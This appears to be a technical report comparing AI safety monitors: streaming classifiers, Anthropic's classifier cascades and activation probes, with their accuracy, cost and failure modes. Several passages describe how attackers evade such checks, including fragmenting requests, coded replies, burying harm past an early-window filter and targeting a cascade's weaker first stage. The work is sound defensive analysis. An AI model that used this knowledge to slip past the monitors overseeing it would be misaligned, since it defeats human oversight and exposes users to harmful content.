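The older method is to classify the finished reply. As with Amazon's and Microsoft's streaming modes, the operator must either hold text back or show it unchecked, but here the choice applies to the whole reply instead of one chunk at a time. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds of 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds per token for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model. At those speeds, holding back a 400-token reply, the recent average at OpenRouter, would keep the user waiting about 4 seconds or about 40. If the service shows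 the text immediately, the user can read and copy a harmful answer before the classifier has checked it.

An operator could also run an ordinary guard classifier repeatedly on the text so far. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on complete replies. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it read each one whole, but 37% when it judged the unfinished text after every token, even though a reply counted as harmful only after ten flagged tokens. The classifier did badly on fragments, which it had not been trained on, and it had hundreds of chances to be wrong about each reply.

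### Deciding early while reading on

An early-window filter and a streaming monitor may both stop a reply after fifty tokens, but the filter gives only one verdict, while the monitor gives one after every token. The monitor's verdict is final only if it is "harmful". A verdict of "harmless so far" lets through just the next token, which is then checked in turn.

A reply that has explained how to do something dangerous stays dangerous however responsibly it ends, so a monitor can stop early in a harmful reply. It has to read a harmless reply to the last word, because a harmful paragraph can follow five harmless ones. The monitor reads every token the user sees.

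### How the Streaming Content Monitor works

Li and colleagues designed their Streaming Content Monitor, published in June 2025, to judge unfinished text from the outset. They therefore needed training data showing where in a reply the harm lay. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, including roughly 12,800 harmful replies. Many pairs come from an existing dataset, and an uncensored version of a Llama model wrote additional harmful replies.

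The researchers labelled the harmful words automatically. A language model split each reply into sentences and labelled each one harmful or harmless. The researchers then discarded replies whose sentence labels contradicted the label of the whole reply. In the harmful sentences that remained, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left out words like "the" and "into". In a sentence about breaking into someone's email, "breaking" and "email" would count as harmful.

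These labels are crude, because "email" is an innocent word, but two more elaborate labeling methods did worse. Li and colleagues compared the methods by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies. A monitor trained on the simple labels scored 97.9 out of 100. The score was 92.8 when a language model had picked out the words to delete to make a reply harmless, and 89.9 when the labels came from comparing how likely each word was under a censored and an uncensored model.

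The monitor uses a Qwen2.5 language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects the prompt and all the text up to that point. A small added layer, the token scorer, converts those numbers into a probability that the token is harmful.

Training also uses a whole-reply scorer, which estimates the probability that the full reply is harmful. It uses the model's numbers for the last token, computed once the model has processed the whole reply. Both scorers share the same underlying model, so learning to judge whole replies also changes how the model represents single tokens. Li and colleagues wanted the token scorer to have some sense of where a reply was heading. They remove the whole-reply scorer after training because, in use, it would have to wait for the end of the reply.

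A logical constraint ties the two scorers together. If a reply is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be harmful too. With c_reply for the whole-reply score and c_max for the highest token score, the probability that this rule holds is

P(rule) = 1 − c_reply + c_reply × c_max

and training penalises the model by −log P(rule). Suppose the whole-reply scorer gives 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2. Then P(rule) is only 0.28 and the penalty is large. If one token scored 0.95, P(rule) would be 0.955 and the penalty would almost vanish.

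The formula constrains the token scores in one direction only, because when c_reply is near 0, P(rule) is near 1 whatever those scores are. The monitor therefore has to learn from the word labels not to flag harmless replies. Removing the constraint lowered macro F1 from 97.9 to 92.5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor and from 97.5 to 96.1 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

In service, the monitor counts the tokens whose score reaches a threshold θ and ends the reply at the k-th:

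Stop at the first token i for which (number of tokens j ≤ i with score ≥ θ) = k

Li and colleagues used k = 4, and the four tokens don't have to be next to each other. As they raised k, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms would annoy people asking ordinary questions.

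The count never resets, so the monitor is more likely to cut off a harmless reply the longer it runs. If one harmless token in 1,000 scored above the threshold, a 400-token reply would average 0.4 such tokens and would rarely reach the four that trigger a stop. A 4,000-token reply would average four, and the monitor would often cut it off. FineHarm is a poor test of this because its harmless replies average only about 216 words.

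### What the 18% figure means

The three sizes of the monitor reached macro F1 scores of 95.6, 97.9 and 97.5. The largest missed 2.8% of harmful replies and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. Classifiers of the same sizes that read each reply whole scored 95.7, 98.2 and 92.8, so the monitor lost little or no accuracy by reading in real time. Li and colleagues report that it reached these scores after seeing only the first 18% of tokens on average.

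The monitor stopped harmful replies 18% of the way through on average. It caught about half of them within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%, but some only towards the end. A monitor that read only the first 18% of every reply would therefore miss some harmful ones.

Suppose the monitor stops five replies after 5% of their tokens, three after 20% and two after 47.5%. The average is 18%, but a filter that read only the first 18% of each reply would catch just five of the ten. To find the 18% mark, the filter would also need each reply's full length before the model had finished writing it.

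Early stopping doesn't save much reading either. If one reply in 100 is harmful, all replies are equally long and the monitor stops the harmful ones after 18% of their tokens, it still reads over 99% of all tokens. Early stopping does reduce the amount of harmful text that reaches users.

The test replies came from the same dataset as the training replies, which also raises the scores. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest version on three other collections of replies and found an average F1 of 74.5. This is the F1 for harmful replies only, so it isn't directly comparable with the macro scores. The best guard that read whole replies averaged 78.0 on the same collections, which suggests that much of the drop comes from harder cases or different labelling policies. Scores on an operator's own traffic are still likely to be below 97.

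### Finding the boundary or forecasting the harm

Partway through a reply, a monitor can check the text so far for harm, or it can estimate whether harm is coming. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, checks the text so far. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained it to find the first token at which a reply has already become unsafe. A separate part of the same model checks the user's prompt.

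To find that boundary in a training reply, they cut the reply off after each token and had several language models write continuations. A token became a candidate if a guard that reads whole texts labeled at least 85% of its continuations unsafe or controversial.

This step alone would have marked some tokens unsafe too early. Zhao and colleagues warn that the continuations may overstate the risk, because language models can drift into harmful text even from a harmless beginning. So they also asked another large model to judge the cut-off text without guessing what would follow. They took the first token that met both conditions as the boundary, and labelled it and everything after it unsafe. In use, the monitor acts only when it flags two tokens in a row, which filters out errors on single tokens.

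StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues at the company SB Intuitions presented in April 2026, forecasts instead. For each unfinished reply, it estimates how harmful the finished version is likely to be:

V(x, y≤t) = E[H(x, y≤t + continuation)]

Here x is the prompt and y≤t is the first t tokens of the reply. The continuation is a random draw from what language models might plausibly write next. H is a judge's score for the completed reply, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and E is the average of that score over all possible continuations.

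Nobody can compute that average exactly, so Kavumba and colleagues estimated it from samples. At each chosen point in a training reply, four language models wrote four continuations each. Qwen3Guard, in a version that reads whole texts, scored all 16, and the mean became the training target:

v_t = (1/16) × (sum of H over the 16 continuations)

If 12 of the continuations were fully harmful and four fully harmless, the target would be 0.75. At the last token the reply is complete, so the target is its actual label. When deployed, StreamGuard stops a reply when its estimate exceeds 0.5 for two tokens in a row.

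Both methods sample continuations in training but use them differently. Suppose a reply has announced the first step in building a bomb but hasn't yet described it, and 12 of 16 continuations turn out harmful. Qwen's rule would still label the text safe, because 75% is below the 85% threshold. With 15 harmful continuations, the share would exceed the threshold, but the second check might find nothing unsafe in the words so far. StreamGuard would be trained on a target of 0.75 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, with the aim of stopping the reply before the instructions begin.

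Sampling and judging all these continuations takes a lot of computation. Kelp, another streaming monitor, needs only a label for each whole reply in training. *Kelp* (2025) reports a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream in most of its comparisons. Fang and colleagues found the reverse, with Kelp averaging 73.2 on harmful replies and the three sizes of Qwen3Guard-Stream averaging between 74.6 and 77.0. Their own monitor, which tracks the internal features of an existing guard, averaged 84.3. Each team that has compared its own monitor with Qwen3Guard-Stream found its own better, so the differences deserve some caution.

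### How the two compare on unsafe replies

Zhao and colleagues collected 813 unsafe replies in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. Their monitor first triggered inside that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Kavumba and colleagues used the same replies to compare the two monitors, but counted any stop by the end of the marked sentence as on time. They also measured false positives on a separate set of harmless replies that share a lot of vocabulary with dangerous requests. All figures in the table are percentages.

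| Monitor and size | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard, 3 billion | 92.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| StreamGuard, 0.6 billion | 92.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | 88.3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

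At the largest size, StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 replies and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64, with practically the same rate of false positives. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting, because this StreamGuard is built on a Llama model and the two teams used different training data. The smallest pair is a fairer comparison, since both are Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters. In that pair, StreamGuard missed half as many unsafe replies with almost no increase in false positives. In the middle pair, StreamGuard wrongly stopped more harmless replies than Qwen3Guard-Stream, but it was also the smaller model.

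The on-time figures should be read alongside the last column, because all 813 replies are unsafe and a monitor that stopped every reply at its first word would score 100%. The test is also weak evidence about harm that arrives late, since the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these replies. A filter that reads only the opening might have done well here too.

Reading the whole reply before judging it still gives slightly better verdicts. On six public collections, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 80.4, while the version of Qwen3Guard that waits for the full reply had 83.6. An operator who streams replies therefore loses two or three points of F1 but can intervene before a reply ends.

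### Whether a monitor can keep up

A monitor that is slower than the model it watches falls further behind with every token. Kavumba and colleagues therefore compare the two speeds:

Decision ratio = time per verdict / time per generated token

If the ratio is below 1, the verdict on one token arrives before the next token appears. Different sizes of StreamGuard took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per verdict on Nvidia's H100 chips, starting from a text of 1,024 tokens. The ratio never exceeded 0.1 with the larger Llama 3 model and ranged from 0.24 to 0.97 with the smaller one. These ratios are averages, so a monitor at 0.97 would sometimes fall behind.

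Even if a monitor keeps up with the model, a service that displays text instantly will show at least the words that triggered the stop, because each verdict comes after the token it concerns and both monitors wait for a second flagged token. Delaying the display by two tokens would hide those words, and with the faster Llama model the delay would be only about 20 milliseconds. This delay wouldn't help with harmful text that the monitor was slow to recognise.

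Monitors of this kind are fast because they reuse their work on earlier tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared theirs with a guard that reread the whole reply so far after every 32 new tokens. For a 400-token reply, such a guard does 13 readings and processes about 2,900 tokens in total. The monitor's processing time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the reply, while the rereading guard's grew much faster.

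### Replies that would have turned out harmless

A monitor that forecasts harm will stop some replies before they contain anything harmful. Li and colleagues give the example of a reply that calls poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, continues with "However", and then offers a guide for people determined to do it anyway. Their monitor had learned to give weight to such turning points. But a reply could equally continue, "However, there are legal ways to hunt", and a monitor that stopped it at "However" would have blocked a harmless answer.

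Accurate forecasts would limit this injustice. StreamGuard stops a reply only when the estimated harm exceeds 0.5, so if that estimate is treated as a probability, at least half of the replies it stopped would have turned out harmful. The rest could still affect many people, and the limit holds only if the forecasts suit the service. They are based on continuations by four models, and the operator's own model may be more likely to continue a risky opening safely. Zhao and colleagues added their second check because of a similar worry about continuations.

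Kavumba and colleagues varied how much weight the forecast gave to the worst outcome. Setting each training target by the most harmful of the 16 continuations, instead of the mean, reduced misses from 4.9% to 3.8% but raised false positives from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the least harmful continuation reduced false positives to 4.1% but raised misses to 8.6%.

The first of those trades looks poor on a service where harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful. Training on the worst continuation would catch about one more harmful reply and wrongly stop about 2,300 more harmless ones. The harmless test replies were deliberately confusing, so the real number of extra wrongful stops would probably be much smaller. But it would have to be more than 2,000 times smaller to equal the number of extra harmful replies caught.

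These results only partly answer the objection. At 8 billion parameters, forecasting with the mean stopped no more harmless replies than looking for the boundary did, so forecasting isn't inherently prone to stopping harmless replies. But the harmless replies in that test were worded like dangerous ones. A more direct test would use replies that start towards something harmful and then turn back, and Kavumba and colleagues don't report separate results for those.

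Monitors that aren't meant to forecast harm can also stop too soon. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in each of 300 replies, then recorded where each monitor intervened. Both the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop before the marked point, even though Qwen3Guard-Stream's training labels place the boundary where the text is already unsafe. Fang and colleagues suspect that the monitors react to individual keywords. The user loses nothing worth having when a monitor stops early in a reply that does become harmful, but the same keyword could also trigger a stop in a harmless reply.

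A false alarm matters less if the service can recover from it. Zhao and colleagues connected Qwen3Guard-Stream to a system that holds back the latest 40 tokens. When the monitor flags a problem, the system deletes the offending part and has the model try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of replies that a judge model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and the judge's quality scores also rose. Users would have waited for about 70 extra tokens on average, or 0.7 seconds at the smaller Llama model's speed. Someone with an innocent question about hunting law would then get a slightly delayed answer instead of one cut off mid-sentence.

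## The case for a light check on everything and a heavy check on a few

A cascade is another way to make false alarms less harmful. If the light classifier that reads every exchange (a prompt with its reply) wrongly flags a question about hunting law, the heavier classifier that checks flagged exchanges can still clear the question.

Supporters of this design would have operators read every token of each request but vary how closely they read. They think operators then needn't choose between a short window and an expensive close reading of everything.

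### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let c1 be the cost of running the first stage on an exchange, c2 the cost of the second stage, and p the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. The average cost per exchange is then

Cost = c1 + p × c2

Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much compute as the model and the second uses 24%, and the first stage passes on 5% of exchanges. The total is 1% + 0.05 × 24% = 2.2%, about an eleventh of what the second stage would use if it checked every exchange. Harmful exchanges are rare, so nearly all of that 5% is harmless traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore calculate compute use from harmless examples alone in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a post from the AI company Anthropic.

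The formula treats the escalated exchanges as average in length. If they were four times as long as the average, that 5% of exchanges would contain 20% of the tokens, and the total would rise to 5.8%.

A cascade catches a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it. If r1 and r2 are the recall of each stage and their misses are independent,

Recall ≈ r1 × r2

Two stages with 95% recall each would together catch about 90% of harmful exchanges if their misses were independent. If both stages tended to miss the same exchanges, combined recall would be higher, because the second stage would have missed many of the exchanges that the first one dropped. But it could not exceed 95%, the recall of the first stage.

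An early-window filter has a similar ceiling, set by what falls inside its window. In a cascade, the operator can raise the ceiling by having the first stage send more exchanges to the second. If the first stage sent on 15% of traffic and caught 99% of harmful exchanges, recall would rise to 94% and the cost to 4.6%.

If the two stages make independent errors, their false positive rates also multiply. A first stage that flags 5% of harmless exchanges and a second that flags 1% would together block only 0.05% of them. In practice, a harmless question that the first classifier wrongly flags is more likely to be flagged by the second, so the real rate would probably be higher.

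### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results for a cascade, but its first system didn't use one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes that system, which had two guard classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote harmful and harmless examples based on the rules, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. The reply classifier is a streaming monitor that predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful.

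In automated tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's ordinary traffic, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260.

People also spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. However, the prototype used larger classifiers than the later system and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result doesn't show how well the later system would resist the same effort.

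### Reading the reply together with the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in checking prompts and replies separately. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments and scatter them through a long text, so the prompt classifier missed it. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that seemed harmless when the reply was checked without the prompt. As with the hospital's patient report, no single piece contains all the information needed to classify it correctly.

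These attacks can make the model much less capable, so the attacker may get poor answers. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on advanced science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference suggests that other attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the whole conversation, so it can use the prompt to interpret coded language in the reply.

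To test the change, Anthropic offered bounties to people who could get forbidden answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier.

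The rate fell by half, but at the old rate 226,000 queries would have produced only about four vulnerabilities, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The exchange classifier also needed about 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now read the replies.

### Adding a smaller classifier in front

To reduce compute, the researchers put a small classifier in front of a newer exchange classifier about three times its size. The small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two together use an average of about 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small one accounts for 77% of that.

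This version needed less than a fifth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Some of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated second stage alone cut compute by a factor of three. The first stage used most of the remaining compute, so the largest further saving had to come from reading everything with less compute.

### How an activation probe works

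At each of its layers, a language model represents every token, together with the text before it, as a list of numbers called activations. It computes them whether or not anyone is checking for harm, so a probe that uses them doesn't have to process the text again. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score z_t means the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%.

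Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give an example using Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a larger gap, about six orders of magnitude, between probes and a separate language model used as a monitor.

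*Prompted to Discriminate* also found that probes detect malicious prompts better if the operator adds a short instruction telling the model to classify the text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that processing this instruction would take about 3% of the model's compute, compared with an illustrative 0.1% for a plain probe.

### Smoothing over 16 tokens

To keep single tokens from setting off false alarms, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the scores over the latest 16 tokens during training:

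Smoothed score at token t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −4, the average is −3.25 and the probe classifies the text as harmless. If all 16 score 2, the average is 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm. In deployment, the probe uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

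The training examples have one label for the whole exchange, which doesn't show where the harm begins. With ordinary training, the probe would be penalised for correctly rating the harmless opening of an exchange that later turned harmful. The researchers avoid most of this by giving more weight to positions with high scores:

Weight of position t = exp(smoothed score at t) / (sum of exp(smoothed score) over all positions)

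A position that scores 2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe therefore receives little penalty for giving a harmless opening a low score, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get forbidden answers. The best version let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching a separate guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the results worse, as did using windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens. The probe and the guard made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about very long prompts.

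### The finished cascade

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange while the model is writing. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the final score combines the two:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges. The table compares this system with the earlier ones.

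| System | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The finished cascade needs about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that the cascade would use roughly 1% of the model's compute if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

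Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. In the later comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of exchanges, so the drop was about a third. The cascade without a probe refused fewer exchanges than the one with it, so adding the probe saved compute but didn't reduce refusals.

The last row of the security figures is based on a single vulnerability, found in about 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours of work. Even at the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would have found only three or four. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. This comparison is better evidence that reading the reply with its conversation helps, although Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards during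 the testing.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the finished system in these tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the cascade of two text classifiers, but only with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why some probes fail on long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on much longer texts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts were short, with the attack prompts under 10,000 tokens. To make long test prompts, the researchers surrounded short ones with public computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

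The table shows how several probes did, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a text classifier for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
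| Rolling attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The first probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 5 each, and the harmless text around it scores −1 per token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.2, so a threshold of zero would catch the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

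An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt. If each harmful token had 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the same request would have 96% of the total weight in the short prompt and 2% in the long one. Chen and colleagues found a similar dilution in guards that read text.

Kramár and colleagues fixed this by changing how the probe combines its scores. Their rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't change the harmful run's score. Misses on long attacks fell from 88% to 3%, even though the probe was trained only on short prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

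This resembles segmentation but needs no extra passes, because the windows slide over activations the model has already computed. Activations on page 30 of a report can also reflect page 2, so a probe might recognise a harmful combination that a text classifier reading each page separately would miss.

The long-prompt test doesn't show whether it can, because each harmful request was complete in itself. Conversations that became harmful over several turns are a closer test. In those, the rolling probe missed 26% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

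As with segmentation, longer prompts have more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught all the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The linear probe with a moving average, from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, flagged almost 14%. A cascade can tolerate more false alarms at the first stage than a filter that blocks immediately, but running a second classifier on a 900,000-token prompt takes a lot of compute.

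### Escalating only the uncertain cases

Google DeepMind's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold and classifies those that score above the upper one as harmful. Only prompts that score in between go to the second stage, a language model.

Recall then depends on the share a of harmful prompts above the upper threshold and the share b in between:

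Recall = a + b × r2

If the probe blocks 80% of harmful prompts outright and sends another 15% to a second stage with 95% recall, the cascade catches about 94% of harmful prompts. Sending both groups to the second stage would catch only about 90%. The drawback of blocking prompts outright is that the second stage can't correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues report that combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their error measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The best cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to one part of the paper, and about 3% according to another. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

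### What the first stage misses

The second stage can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage clears. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this may allow new attacks, because an attacker only has to get past the weaker classifier. Their two-stage systems sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, probably because the stages made different mistakes. That advantage could disappear if attackers concentrated on the first stage.

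In the Gemini results, the rolling probe missed 42% of harmful prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A cascade from the probe to Flash could catch some of the prompts the probe missed by lowering the threshold for escalation, but it would also send more harmless prompts to Flash.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard probes are to fool. Anthropic says a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues earlier warned that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are part of the model being attacked. The later bounty results are encouraging, but they come from a probe and a text classifier working together, so they don't show how well the probe would do alone.

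Anthropic's system has more chances than Google DeepMind's to catch a harmful request that the first stage misses. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring while the model writes, so an exchange that looked harmless at first can still trigger an escalation, whereas the Gemini probes check only the input.

An operator can estimate what the first stage misses by sending a random sample of cleared exchanges to the second stage. With the compute figures in the earlier example, checking 1% of them would add about 0.2 percentage points of compute. The sample would reveal only harm that the second stage can detect, and the sample would have to be large on a service where harm is rare.

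### Who can use a probe

The shop that rents a model from another company can't add its own probe, because an outside gateway can't reach the model's activations. The model's provider may run one, however. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can add a probe, but it would need to train a new one when it switched models, because a probe's weights fit only the model whose activations it was trained on.

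The shop could still build a cascade from two text classifiers. In Anthropic's comparison, that design used about eight times as much compute as the cascade with a probe, but less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier. A text classifier can also block a request before the model starts, which saves more of the model's compute than blocking with a probe, because a probe only works once the model has processed at least part of the prompt.

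## Where harmful content sits, and whether it moves

How much the unread part of a long text matters depends on where the harmful content is and whether someone put it there deliberately.

Most people who paste a long document into a chat aren't thinking about filters, so a harmful passage could be anywhere in it. Someone who knows that the filter reads only the opening can put the passage later. The same filter may catch most of the harmful content from people who don't consider it and none from people who know how it works, so a single recall figure can't describe its performance on both groups.

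### Harm that nobody has placed

For careless senders, an early-window filter's recall is s × r, as before: the chance that the evidence lies inside the window times the classifier's recall there. If a harmful passage is equally likely to be anywhere in a request of L tokens, a window of W tokens gives

Recall = (W / L) × r

A 512-token window covers 2.6% of a 20,000-token request, so it has a 2.6% chance of including harmful content placed at a random point. A classifier that recognises 90% of the harm in its window would have a recall of 2.3%, and a perfect classifier would raise that only to 2.6%.

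This assumes a single sign of harm. If a request contains k separate signs, each equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that at least one falls inside the window is

1 − (1 − W / L)^k

With ten signs the chance is 23%, and with a hundred it is 93%. Evenly spread harm is therefore a serious problem for an early-window filter only when it is sparse.

In FineHarm, the dataset Li and colleagues built for their streaming monitor, harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the harmful replies, but harmful sentences are common enough that the opening of a reply probably includes one. These replies average about 420 words in 21 sentences, and 46% of the sentences are harmful. If each sentence were harmful independently of the others, the first five would include a harmful one in 95% of replies. The true figure is likely to be lower because harmful sentences probably come in runs. A 512-token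 window would still hold most of an average reply.

In the 813 unsafe replies that Kavumba and colleagues used to test StreamGuard, annotators marked the first sentence as the start of the harm in 91% of cases. This pattern looks very different from FineHarm's but doesn't contradict it, because FineHarm labels every harmful word, while these annotators marked only where the harm begins. A reply that is harmful from its first sentence to its last can fit both patterns.

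A test set like this raises the score of any filter that checks only openings. A filter that judged the first sentence perfectly and checked nothing else would catch 91% of the replies on time, slightly more than the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream caught by checking further. Only about 73 of the replies test whether a monitor catches harm that comes later, and missing all of them would lower its score by just nine points.

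Researchers still use these replies to compare monitors. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) found that a monitor called ToRA caught 83.6% on them and a rival called SingProbe caught 71.8%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. On another collection, SingProbe did better than ToRA. This reversal is a reason not to rely on one test set, though the position of the harmful content may not explain it.

Harm also seems to appear early in other collections of replies. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a reply after each sentence. Across five benchmarks, it caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. But an early flag doesn't prove that the harm had already appeared, because monitors can stop a reply too soon, as Fang and colleagues found.

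For replies, the evidence mostly favours early windows, because a model that has agreed to a harmful request usually produces the harmful content near the start. But nearly all of the replies studied come from test collections, where the typical harmful reply answers a harmful prompt. They provide little evidence about a long report that a model writes for an innocent user and that turns harmful on its eighth page.

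### Prompts, documents and tool results

Data on where harm occurs in real prompts are much scarcer. Ronchetti's comparison of the first, middle and last 256 tokens of long prompts suggests that signs of harm often run through the whole text. Most other studies of position in prompts are experiments in which researchers put harmful text at chosen places. These experiments measure how well a guard recognises harm at each place, but not how often people put it there.

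Chen and colleagues placed each harmful text at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Their guards processed the whole input, yet recall was higher at the two ends than in the middle at every length. For prompts, the gap grew from about 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. At 32,768 words, recall at the end fell from 55% to 31%, and its advantage largely disappeared. For replies, recall was highest at the start at every length.

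On inputs of around 8,000 to 16,000 words, one of Nvidia's guards had a 44-point gap in recall between harmful passages at the ends and in the middle, while PolyGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard handled long inputs well. Recall was also about 2 to 4 points higher when the surrounding text was on a related topic, so tests with random filler may slightly understate recall on real documents, which tend to stay on one subject.

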